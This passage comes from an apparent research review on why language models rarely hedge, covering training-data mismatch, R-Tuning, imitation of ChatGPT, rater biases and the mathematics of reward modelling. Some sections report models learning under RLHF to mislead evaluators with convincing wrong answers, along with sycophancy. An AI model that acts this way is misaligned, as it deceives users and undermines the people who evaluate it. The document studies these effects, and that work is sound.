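As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers, while the second answered "I don't know" more often. The third model's rate of "I don't know" hardly depended on whether a question was familiar. Because only the example answers differed, this is causal evidence for the central step of the mismatch argument. It also shows that admissions of ignorance added to a dataset have to match what the particular model doesn't know.

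Kang and colleagues counted right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and did not count hedges. The same mathematics would apply to hedges, though. Suppose a share $h$ of the unfamiliar examples contain a hedge, and the model hedges on unfamiliar questions with probability $q$. Its average penalty for this choice is

$$-h\ln q-(1-h)\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q=h$. A model trained on examples with no hedges would learn to use none on unfamiliar questions, and one trained on examples that always hedged unfamiliar answers would learn to hedge them.

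The team also found this pattern with reinforcement learning, where the model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if "I don't know" also lost 3 points, and abstained more often if it carried no penalty. Whether the model guesses blindly therefore depends on the incentives at each stage of training, and example answers set those incentives only during instruction tuning.

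A model can make fewer errors without hedging more. In an illustration by Kang and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on biographies full of unfamiliar details gave a long account of Edith Wilson, a former first lady of the United States, that included the false claim that she was married to Lyndon Johnson. A model fine-tuned on biographies that left such details out wrote only that she was a former first lady. The second answer is better because it claims less, but it doesn't hedge either.

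### Training models to say they are unsure

Several methods build on this idea by writing example answers to suit what a model knows. In an early one, *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then built each training example from the question, the correct answer and a follow-up: "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The example ended with "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

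They fine-tuned three models this way and compared them with copies that had ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. One comparison used unanswerable questions from SelfAware, which a model should decline to answer. The table gives the share that each model declined.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 18.9% | 5.2% | 91.0% |
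| LLaMA 7B | 17.0% | 34.8% | 95.5% |
| LLaMA 13B | 28.0% | 12.2% | 96.6% |

The two middle columns provide a small test of the mismatch argument. Ordinary fine-tuning on plain answers made two of the models much less likely to decline to answer and the third about twice as likely. The pattern was the same on two other sets of unanswerable questions. Plain examples can therefore suppress admissions of ignorance, but they don't always.

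A model could reach the high figures in the last column by claiming to be unsure about everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gain was on MMLU, where LLaMA 13B's score rose from 51.9 to 68.9 out of 100. In one of the two exceptions, LLaMA 7B's score fell from 78.1 to 74.6 on factual questions from subjects outside its training set.

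R-Tuning doesn't show that a model has learned to hedge, because "I am unsure" is a reply to a fixed follow-up question, and the answer before it still contains no hedge. A user who didn't ask the follow-up question would see no sign of doubt. The label is also binary, so it can't distinguish slight doubt from a pure guess.

The team tried a version that needs no answer key. They asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as "unsure". This version scored higher than the original in 8 of the 12 comparisons. Like other methods based on consistency, it can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

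*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) calls R-Tuning widely adopted and applies it to models that look up documents before answering. In this version, the example answer is "I don't know" when the model doesn't know the answer. The paper also adds documents to the training prompts and chooses the example answer based on whether the model knows the answer with their help. These methods train models to refuse, which is useful when a model has no idea. But a refusal withholds a guess that might be right 60% of the time, whereas a hedged answer would include it.

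Two later methods train models to hedge. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes one that samples ten answers to a question, measures how much their meanings vary, and uses that variation to assign a confidence level. The training data are 200 questions, each with 40 responses worded to match its confidence level.

The other is the method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, which trains a model on its own answers and so avoids examples by a writer who knows things the model doesn't. For each of 5,654 questions, the researchers sampled ten answers and estimated the model's confidence in each one by checking how often the others contradicted it. A second model then added a matching hedge to the answer, such as "possible" for a confidence of about 0.5 or "very likely" for 0.85. The researchers kept wrong answers in the data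 because they wanted to change how the model expresses its beliefs, not the beliefs themselves.

Before this training, OLMo 2 7B had a faithfulness score of 0.53, and a prompt asking it to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.55. Training raised it to 0.79, and raised the Tülu 3 model's score from 0.52 to 0.71. The larger OLMo 2 13B improved almost as much on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on, while its accuracy across the three sets fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

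A model that hedged every answer as fifty-fifty would score about 0.75, so these scores alone don't prove that the hedges are well placed. The sample answers suggest, though, that the hedges vary with the question. The trained OLMo 2 13B wrote that it was "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it wrote "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director", which is an odd answer but does warn the reader that the name is probably wrong.

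This intervention is the most direct evidence here about hedges, and it used the same next-token training that otherwise produces unhedged answers. It doesn't establish that ordinary example answers caused these models to write without hedges, because nobody trained a comparison model on ordinary data with the hedges restored.

### Instruction-tuned models that still hedged

Some instruction-tuned models seem to be counterexamples to the mismatch argument. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 still used more hedges than boosters, and Llama 2's chat version used about as many hedge words as its base version. These results rule out the claim that instruction tuning removes hedges regardless of the example answers.

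These results are compatible with the more limited claim that a model learns to hedge about as often as its examples do. If OpenAI's writers hedged now and then, text-davinci-002 would have learned to do the same. OpenAI has not published those examples, so outsiders can't check how often they hedge. Most of the prompts given to text-davinci-002 also asked for epistemic markers, and a model may still be able to hedge on request even after it stops hedging in its ordinary answers.

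The argument also doesn't explain boosters such as "I'm 100% certain." Examples that state facts plainly teach a model to do the same, so boosters must come from somewhere else. The lack of hedges may not have started with example answers either, since the small base models that Chen and colleagues tested already left hedges out of more than nine in ten answers. Plain examples may do more to preserve that pattern and make it the standard way of answering a question than to create it.

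### Answers copied from other models

Many example answers now come from other language models, which adds a second mismatch. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to give made-up answers more often, because it has learned fewer facts than ChatGPT. Goldberg adds that it may learn to decline questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT declined them.

A model trained on ChatGPT's answers would also learn their wording. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time and hedged 7.5% of its answers. A model trained on answers like these would learn to hedge about as often, and its hedges would at best reflect ChatGPT's uncertainty rather than its own.

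In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. They used up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good or better. Yet the fine-tuned models were no more accurate than their base models on a set of factual questions, and adding more conversations didn't help.

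The team thinks this happened because the copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. In one example, both ChatGPT and a copy explained a technique from reinforcement learning with an opening summary, a list of differences and a conclusion. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the copy's was entirely wrong. The raters were not experts and could easily miss such errors.

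This is good evidence that style spreads more easily than knowledge, but Gudibande and colleagues described the confident tone without counting hedges. Another of their results complicates the mismatch argument. When they trained a model on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, its accuracy on similar questions rose sharply, close to ChatGPT's. So a model trained to imitate a better-informed source doesn't only guess. The examples may have helped it use facts it had already learned.

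Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, compared model-written and human-written examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on either Alpaca, with answers generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, with answers written by volunteers, using the same number of examples from each. They measured the calibration error of the token probabilities on ordinary text, on facts from Wikipedia and on MMLU.

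Training on Alpaca damaged calibration more than training on OpenAssistant did. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, but its calibration worsened with further passes. The damage was smaller with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are so alike. A GPT-3 model generated all of them from just 175 human-written tasks, and a plot of the answers' meanings showed tighter clusters than for OpenAssistant. But the two datasets also differ in topics, wording and the facts they contain, so the experiment can't separate the effect of low variety from that of a mismatch in knowledge. It also measured probabilities rather than wording, so it doesn't show whether model-written examples reduce hedging.

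Developers have a practical reason to keep using such data. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the same general requests with three kinds of answers. The model's responses won 1.9% of comparisons against GPT-4's after training on human answers, 3.6% after training on human answers that GPT-3.5 had rewritten in its own style, and 5.7% after training on GPT-3.5's own answers.

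Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the more uniform style of the model-written answers. Answers by the small chat model Llama 2 13B helped with general requests, giving a win rate of 6.2%, even though they were less correct than the human ones (rated 3.5 compared with 4.1). They did not help in programming, where tests can expose mistakes. Another Llama model judged the responses to the general requests, so part of the gain may come from a preference for model-written prose. A developer who selects data by such scores will tend to choose answers written by earlier chat models, along with whatever hedging habits those models had.

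## What human raters reward

Preference tuning can teach a model to leave out hedges if raters tend to choose answers without them. Raters might do this because they like confidence, in which case they should prefer "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" to "It's Nouakchott". They might dislike doubt, in which case they should rank "I think it's Nouakchott" below both. Or they might ignore the wording and choose more accurate or complete answers, which happen to contain fewer hedges.

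A developer can warn raters against favoring answers just because they sound confident, but if the hedged answers really are worse, raters are right to prefer the confident ones.

### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for hedges and boosters: OpenAI's datasets of answers to questions and of summaries, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations, and a set of synthetic instruction pairs. The last dataset's name suggests that not every label in it came from a person.

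| Texts containing | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Boosters | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both differences are statistically significant, and both are tiny. Every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so the share of hedged texts that won is

$$\frac{4.47}{4.47+5.02}\approx 0.47,$$

where a coin toss would give 0.5. For texts with boosters the share is 0.48. A model that imitated only the chosen texts would hedge in 4.47% of its answers, compared with 4.75% for all the texts together. Preferences this weak can't remove most of a model's hedges unless later training enlarges them.

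Zhou and colleagues also compared the types of text directly and found that raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. Raters chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. The researchers conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not toward certainty.

The three figures aren't fully consistent, however. If plain answers beat hedged and boosted answers by the same margin, raters should like hedged and boosted answers about equally. Each figure comes from different pairs of answers, so other differences between the answers probably explain part of the discrepancy.

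Accuracy could be one of them, because wrong answers in Sadi and colleagues' study contained hedges more often than right ones, 24.7% compared with 11.1%. Suppose every pair sets a right answer against a wrong one, and raters recognise and choose the right one in 15% of pairs and choose at random in the rest. Hedges would then appear in about 16.9% of chosen answers and 18.9% of rejected ones. The ratio between those rates is 1.12, the same as in the preference datasets, even though these raters don't care about hedges. The hedging rates come from different models and questions, so this only illustrates that a slight preference for right answers could produce the gap.

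An average close to 50% can also hide large differences between raters. If nine raters in ten were indifferent to hedges and the tenth chose the hedged text only 20% of the time, hedged texts would still win 47% of comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters' choices don't express a settled preference, because people often form an opinion on the spot or answer only because the form requires it. When the team left out the least consistent raters, the majority's judgement about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They didn't study hedging, but many raters may have no opinion about a stray "perhaps".

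### Uncertainty, deflection and an authoritative tone

Researchers find larger effects when they look at whole ways of answering instead of particular phrases. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair. This small network breaks data down into recurring features, which a language model described in words. The team then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

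In the Helpful and Harmless data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question instead of answering directly lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, the one that did this would win about 43% of the time and the other 57%. In a dataset built from Reddit votes, being definitive and unqualified raised an answer's win rate by 8 points.

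The 14-point penalty probably reflects a dislike of non-answers more than of hedges. If someone asks for the capital of Mauritania, "I think it's Nouakchott" answers the question, but "I'm not sure what you mean" doesn't. The feature occurred in 23% of the data, whereas Zhou and colleagues found hedges in about 5% of texts across four datasets that included this one. Descriptions of related features in the same data mention confusion and reluctance, which also suggests that the method mostly detected failures to answer.

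Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because their method was unlikely to detect whether an answer was correct. Their results therefore can't show whether raters penalise a hedge in a correct factual answer. The features also explained the Helpful and Harmless data poorly, achieving only about 30% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

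Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs from the same Anthropic dataset using features they had chosen in advance. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes. GPT-4 judged which answer in each pair had more of each feature, and the team fitted the model

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

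Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. If two answers differ in only one feature, and its weight is 0.24, the answer with more of it has a 56% chance of winning. The largest effect in the study was about this size. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of raters' choices, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

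The feature most relevant to hedging was how authoritative and assertive an answer sounded. GPT-4's instructions described such answers as confident, commanding or forceful ones that "may not adequately express nuance". In some versions of the analysis, this feature predicted raters' choices better than agreement with the user. The analysis included truthfulness as a separate feature, so tone seems to influence choices apart from accuracy, at least as far as GPT-4 could judge accuracy.

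This is consistent with the finding that raters don't favour boosters, because plain statements can sound authoritative too. Raters may like an expert tone without liking phrases that assert expertise.

### Changing the tone deliberately

The datasets record choices between answers that differ in many ways. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to vary only the tone. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included an instruction, hidden from the raters, to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Others included an instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to use simple or complex language, and the rest had no instruction about style.

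One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the resulting 1,500 outputs from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Because the instructions could also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error.

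| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious outputs and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the reverse. The researchers found errors at about 11 times the crowdworkers' rate in assertive outputs, but at less than twice their rate in cautious outputs. The pattern was similar for misrepresentations of the material in the prompt. Crowdworkers found these in 2.6% of assertive outputs and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the researchers found them in 19.3% and 14.6%.

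The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may explain why they had fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers found more errors in them. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but no less accurate. Raters had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression of an answer first and then let it affect how they judge the details. If a cautious answer seems unhelpful, raters could judge its facts more harshly for the same reason.

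The exact error rates are uncertain. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five conditions, each had about 60, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only seven or eight outputs. The researchers also acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. The reversal in the crowdworkers' ratings is more convincing than the size of any single gap.

Raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like confidence. Assertive outputs received only slightly higher quality scores than those written without a style instruction, while cautious outputs scored lowest. Across outputs, quality correlated more strongly with assertiveness (0.68) than with complexity (0.53).

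Hosking and colleagues leave open whether assertiveness makes an answer seem better or a good answer seems more assertive. The second possibility is hard to rule out because they asked raters, "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" A correct and complete answer is usually more persuasive than a poor one, whatever its tone, so some of the 0.68 could reflect quality.

The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of their main results and report that including them didn't change the conclusions much. But some of the remaining answers changed in content as well as tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin, roughly described how to make ordinary gin, and suggested a recipe website. A rater who scores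 that answer lower is penalising the lack of a sloe gin recipe rather than the hedging.

The experiment therefore shows that telling a model to sound unsure lowers its ratings, but it doesn't show that the hedges are the reason. A cleaner test would compare two copies of the same recipe, with "I think" added to one. Raters would judge some recipes they knew to be right, some they knew to be wrong and some they couldn't check.

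High quality didn't require a highly assertive tone. At the same quality score, Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B Chat. Llama 2 was trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, and Hosking and colleagues offer the comparison as preliminary evidence that RLHF can raise assertiveness more than quality. But the two models also came from different companies and differed in size and training data.

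### Answers that raters can't check

Someone who can't verify an answer has to rely on how convincing it sounds. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, crowdworkers compared a truthful correction with an explanation to an answer that agreed with the mistake. The researchers had made the false answers persuasive by choosing the best of 4,096 attempts. Five people judged each pair without internet access or any other way to check facts.

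People tended to prefer the truthful correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. (The study's widely quoted figures of 95% and 45% describe a preference model's choices, not people's.) The mistaken belief was attributed to someone else, so the raters' errors aren't easily explained by a wish to hear their own opinions confirmed. They seem to have had trouble telling a good explanation from a persuasive one.

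This experiment compared true and false explanations and didn't vary hedging. It is still relevant because a hedge is most useful when the reader can't check the answer, which is also when raters are worst at recognising a confident mistake. If both answers look plausible and one admits doubt, a rater may choose the other for that reason.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. To test whether the reward was responsible, the researchers repeated the training with a perfect one, given only for a correct answer to a question or a program that passed every test.

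Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, the reward did not encourage good explanations. The model's answers became more accurate, but its explanations were still generally unconvincing, so evaluators often chose "unsure" instead of approving the answer.

"Unsure" here refers to the evaluators' doubt, and the experiment doesn't report how often the model hedged. It does show that higher accuracy can accompany lower approval, and vice versa. A developer who trains for approval has a reason to make explanations more convincing, possibly by removing expressions of doubt.

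### What raters are asked to do

Instructions to raters may encourage or discourage hedging without mentioning it. Hosking and colleagues told the people who scored quality to use "whatever criteria you think are important" and to imagine how happy they would be with each answer as a user. They didn't ask these raters to consider accuracy or whether the answer's confidence was justified, so a rater could follow the instructions correctly and still prefer an answer because it was clean and direct.

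The people who marked errors had stricter instructions and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair, at a typical rate of over £13 an hour, which implies they usually spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and two answers, check both for several kinds of error and give an overall score. The people who scored only quality earned £0.30 per pair, which implies they spent less than a minute and a half on each, so it isn't surprising that they missed factual errors in fluent text.

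Small changes in the task can alter what raters reward. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores from people who had first looked for errors followed those errors more closely than scores from people who hadn't. In their first experiment, where people judged quality by their own criteria, refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect.

A developer could therefore ask raters to check whether each claim deserves its level of confidence before they choose a response. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest training raters to recognise a possible bias against uncertainty. They also mention swapping the labels on some existing comparisons, but warn that this could introduce new biases.

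Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another easy to act on. A rater who wants something to act on may see "this probably works" as a weakness, while one who wants information may value the "probably". If a dataset combines their choices without recording what each rater meant by "helpful", it can show a weak average dislike of hedges that neither rater has.

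### The case for the raters

Raters may prefer plain statements because plain statements serve readers better. In the Marvin game, players relied on 86% of plain statements and 10% of hedged ones. Suppose an answer has a probability $c$ of being right, a reader relies on it with probability $r$, and relying on it gains 1 point if it is right and loses $L$ points if it is wrong. Looking it up scores zero. The answer is then worth

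$$V=r\,[\,c-L(1-c)\,].$$

With $c=0.8$ and $L=1$, the plain answer scores 0.52 points and the hedged one 0.06, because the hedge leads most readers to check something that was probably right. The plain answer scores higher whenever $c$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 50% in this example.

The balance changes when mistakes do more harm. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a plain statement helps only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. At 80%, the plain statement is worth −0.86 and the hedged answer is worth −0.10. A preference for plain answers that makes sense for trivia would be harmful for drug doses. The formula also favours hedges because it assumes that checking an answer takes no time. If checking does take time, needless hedges are worse for readers.

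Even raters who know the correct answers could teach a model to stop hedging. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers and is right about 60 of them. An honest answer would include "I think" every time. But if a rater with an answer key prefers the unhedged version of each correct answer and the hedged version of each wrong one, the unhedged versions win 60 comparisons to 40. The same would happen at any confidence above 50%.

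Each choice in this example is reasonable on its own, but raters judge one pair of answers at a time, and calibration is a property of many answers. Raters can see whether an answer is right, but not how sure the model was or how often it is right when it is that sure. They also can't reward a hedge for making the model's unhedged statements elsewhere more trustworthy.

Other apparent biases in preference data have turned out to depend on context. Movva and colleagues found that in one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. About three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably wasn't the reason. When the team read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Hedged answers could likewise lose because their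 hedges are unnecessary in context.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets for sycophancy and found that chosen answers were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. Ties were common, the difference varied by dataset, and the largest differences often came from cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Researchers would similarly need to separate necessary hedges from needless ones before calling raters biased against hedging.

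People don't always reject hedged answers. The human judges in the *MetaFaith* experiments usually preferred the answers that models gave with metacognitive prompts. People therefore probably don't have a fixed dislike of doubt, though the prompts may have changed other parts of the answers besides the hedges.

### Caution on contested questions

Raters seem to favour some kinds of caution on moral and political questions. Movva and colleagues analysed PRISM, a dataset in which people discussed subjects such as abortion and religion with 21 language models. Answers lost 8 points in win rate when they asserted definitive opinions instead of staying neutral, and gained 9 points when they used a neutral, formal tone and avoided partisan language.

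Raters also penalized answers that declined to express personal opinions on controversial topics. These answers lost 14 points, more than answers that gave definitive opinions. On questions about abortion, answers with substantive information gained 11 points. The researchers conclude that people wanted models to engage with the question in a balanced way.

This kind of caution differs from doubt about a fact. A speaker can say "People disagree about whether abortion is wrong" with complete confidence, while one who says "I think the capital is Nouakchott" admits they may be mistaken. A model could learn from PRISM to present several views without learning when to hedge a date or a name.

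Raters' preferences also vary with context outside politics. In Community Alignment, a dataset with many requests for advice and recommendations, answers that depended on the user's preferences and circumstances won only about 1 percentage point more often than definitive recommendations. The Reddit voters, by contrast, favoured unqualified answers. Developers often combine such datasets for preference tuning, so a model may receive conflicting training signals about whether to qualify its answers.

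These preferences are consistent with how current models hedge. In essays, models leave questions open more often than people do, but they tend to state wrong facts without hedging. Raters may have contributed to both habits by rewarding balance on disputed subjects and directness elsewhere. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has trained otherwise identical models on the two kinds of preference data and compared how they hedge.

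## How reward models and preference tuning enlarge a small preference

In public preference datasets, texts with hedges win about 47% of their comparisons. Preference tuning can turn this slight preference against hedges into a strong tendency in the chat model, because it converts raters' choices into scores and moves the model toward high-scoring answers rather than simply copying the winning texts.

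### From choices to scores

A reward model reads a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a single number, $R(x,y)$. Developers usually start from an instruction-tuned model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. They train it on pairs in which a rater chose answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$. Leng and colleagues give the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\bigr)\bigr].$$

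The function $\sigma$, the same one that Sharma and colleagues used in their model of raters' choices, turns the difference between two scores into a predicted chance that raters will choose the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If raters choose plain answers over otherwise identical hedged ones with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when the plain answers lead by

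$$\Delta=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If raters prefer plain answers 55 to 45, those answers lead by $\ln(55/45)\approx 0.20$ in reward. The preference has not grown yet, because $\sigma(0.20)$ is 0.55 and the reward model predicts the same split.

If many raters lean slightly against "I think", collecting more comparisons won't remove that preference, only measure it more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes independent errors, which shrink toward zero as developers pool more choices, from a systematic shift, which changes the fitted scores. A shared preference against "I think" is a systematic shift, unlike occasional misclicks.

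### From scores to behaviour

In RLHF, developers then adjust the chat model to earn high scores while staying close to the model they started from. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) writes the objective as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective pulls the model back. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its score:

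$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The derivation is short if answers differ only in whether they contain a hedge. Let $h_0$ be the share of hedged answers before tuning and $h$ the share afterwards. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes

$$-\Delta h-\beta\Bigl[h\ln\frac{h}{h_0}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}\Bigr],$$

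and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{h}{1-h}=\frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose raters choose the hedged answer 45% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.20, and the starting model hedges 30% of its answers. The odds of a hedge are then 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. With $\beta=0.1$, tuning multiplies those odds by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, which lowers them to 0.058. The tuned model hedges about 5% of its answers.

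The starting rate, the 55–45 split and the value of $\beta$ are illustrative rather than measured. The result depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta=1$ the hedging rate would fall only from 30% to 26%, and at $\beta=0.05$ it would fall below 1%. If the 47% win rate in the public datasets came from direct comparisons between hedged and plain answers, the hedging rate would fall from 30% to between 11% and 12% at $\beta=0.1$.

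*Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying every reward score by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce chat models that hedge at very different rates. DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model, because it treats $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward, so the same equation holds at its optimum.

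If developers removed the pull toward the starting model, even a 51–49 preference would eliminate hedges. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". The paper proposes a different form of regularisation, under which the model gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. In the example, the model would write plain answers 55% of the time and hedged ones 45%.

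That proposal suits questions of opinion, and the paper requires matching only for questions with no single correct answer. If a model asked for the capital of Mauritania hedged 45% of the time because 45% of raters didn't mind hedges, its hedges would not indicate how likely its answer was to be correct.

### When a penalty on hedges doesn't reduce them

The worked example gives all hedged answers one score and all plain answers another. Real scores vary within each group, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a condition that allows for this variation. Tuning makes a behaviour more common if the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is higher among answers that show it than among answers that don't. Comparing the average of $R$ in the two groups isn't enough to predict whether the behaviour will become more common.

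Suppose every plain answer scores 0, half the hedged answers score −0.6 and the other half score 0.2. Hedged answers are still 0.20 worse on average, but at $\beta=0.1$ the hedging rate would rise from 30% to 61%, because the exponential weights the hedged answers that score 0.2 so heavily. A small average penalty therefore reduces hedging only if the highest-scoring answers also tend to be plain. It would help to know how reward models score hedges in the best answers, but the tests so far mostly use very short answers.

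The same paper analyses best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Even a tiny penalty for hedging can determine which answer is kept. If plain answers always score slightly higher, the developer keeps a hedged answer only when every candidate contains a hedge. With four candidates and a 30% hedging rate, that happens $0.3^4$ of the time, or 0.8%. Selection therefore reduces hedging from 30% to 0.8% without further training of the chat model.

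These equations describe ideal solutions, and real training may stop well short of them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* traces a shift in raters' choices through the same stages and leaves open how large the effect is in real systems. The equations show that a chat model can strongly avoid hedges even if raters only slightly prefer answers without them, but they don't measure how much of the missing hedging in any particular model came about this way.

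### How reward models score hedges

Researchers can test a reward model directly by giving it answers that differ only in wording. Zhou and colleagues did this with an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. They used it to score answers to questions about capital cities. Each answer began with one of 30 openings that chat models often produce.

| Opening | Average reward | How often people relied on it |
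|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Booster | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

The right-hand column comes from the Marvin game. People treated boosters and plain statements almost alike, but the reward model scored boosters about 3.2 points lower than plain statements. It seems to have penalised both hedges and boosters.

A chat model that learned from those scores would ordinarily write plain statements. When a prompt required it to express its certainty, a plain statement would no longer be an option, so it would favor boosters, which score far higher than hedges. The RLHF models in the same study behaved roughly this way, so the scores could help explain these two seemingly conflicting habits.

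The reward model scores plain statements 5.9 points above hedges. Applying $\sigma$ to that gap gives a predicted 99.7% chance that raters would choose the plain version. Yet the datasets used to train this reward model showed only a slight preference against hedges. This suggests that the preference can start growing in the reward model, before anyone tunes a chat model.

However, the test was very artificial, because the replies were only openings such as "I think it's", without the name of a city. Raters had probably never compared anything like them, and a reward model's scores for unfamiliar text can be erratic. The order of the three averages is therefore more informative than the distances between them.

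Leng and colleagues used complete responses from RewardBench, a collection of requests that each have a better and a worse response. They told the reward model that responses should include a confidence score from 0 to 10, then attached random scores that were either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

When two answers were identical except for their confidence scores, the one with the high score consistently earned more reward. This held even for the worse responses, where high confidence isn't reasonable. When the better response had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the models, which normally told the two apart well, gave the higher reward to the worse response much more often. The tests included a reward model for PPO and a DPO-trained chat model, whose probabilities imply a reward.

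Since the text of each answer stayed the same, only the number could have caused the difference. But the experiment only compared high confidence with low confidence. It never tested "Confidence: 9" against the same answer with no score, so it doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that plain statements score best. Both tests found a penalty for expressing doubt.

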